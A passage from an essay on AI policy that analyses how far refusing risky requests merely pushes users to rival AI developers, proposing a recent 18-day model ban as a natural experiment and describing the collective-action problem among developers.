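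We can't determine the size of *d* from this, and it surely varies with the kind of user. A business that needs a chatbot for customer service can switch in an afternoon, but somebody who impulsively asks a chatbot for help with a crime may not try a second one. When only one model has a dangerous skill, users can't get it elsewhere, so displacement starts near zero and grows as other developers catch up. Restraint is therefore most effective in the first months after a new capability appears.

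The ban in June was a natural experiment, because customers lost a leading model for 18 days for reasons unrelated to price or quality. Other developers' usage records for those days, compared with the weeks before and after, would show how many people switched, to which models and for what kinds of task. The developers could publish the totals without identifying anyone.

Displacement is also a convenient argument, since every developer can make it. If five developers each reason that a customer they turn away will go to one of the other four, all five will serve the customer, even if each would prefer that nobody did. Each is right about the effect of refusing alone, but if all five refused, the customer would have nowhere to go, at least until a sixth developer caught up.
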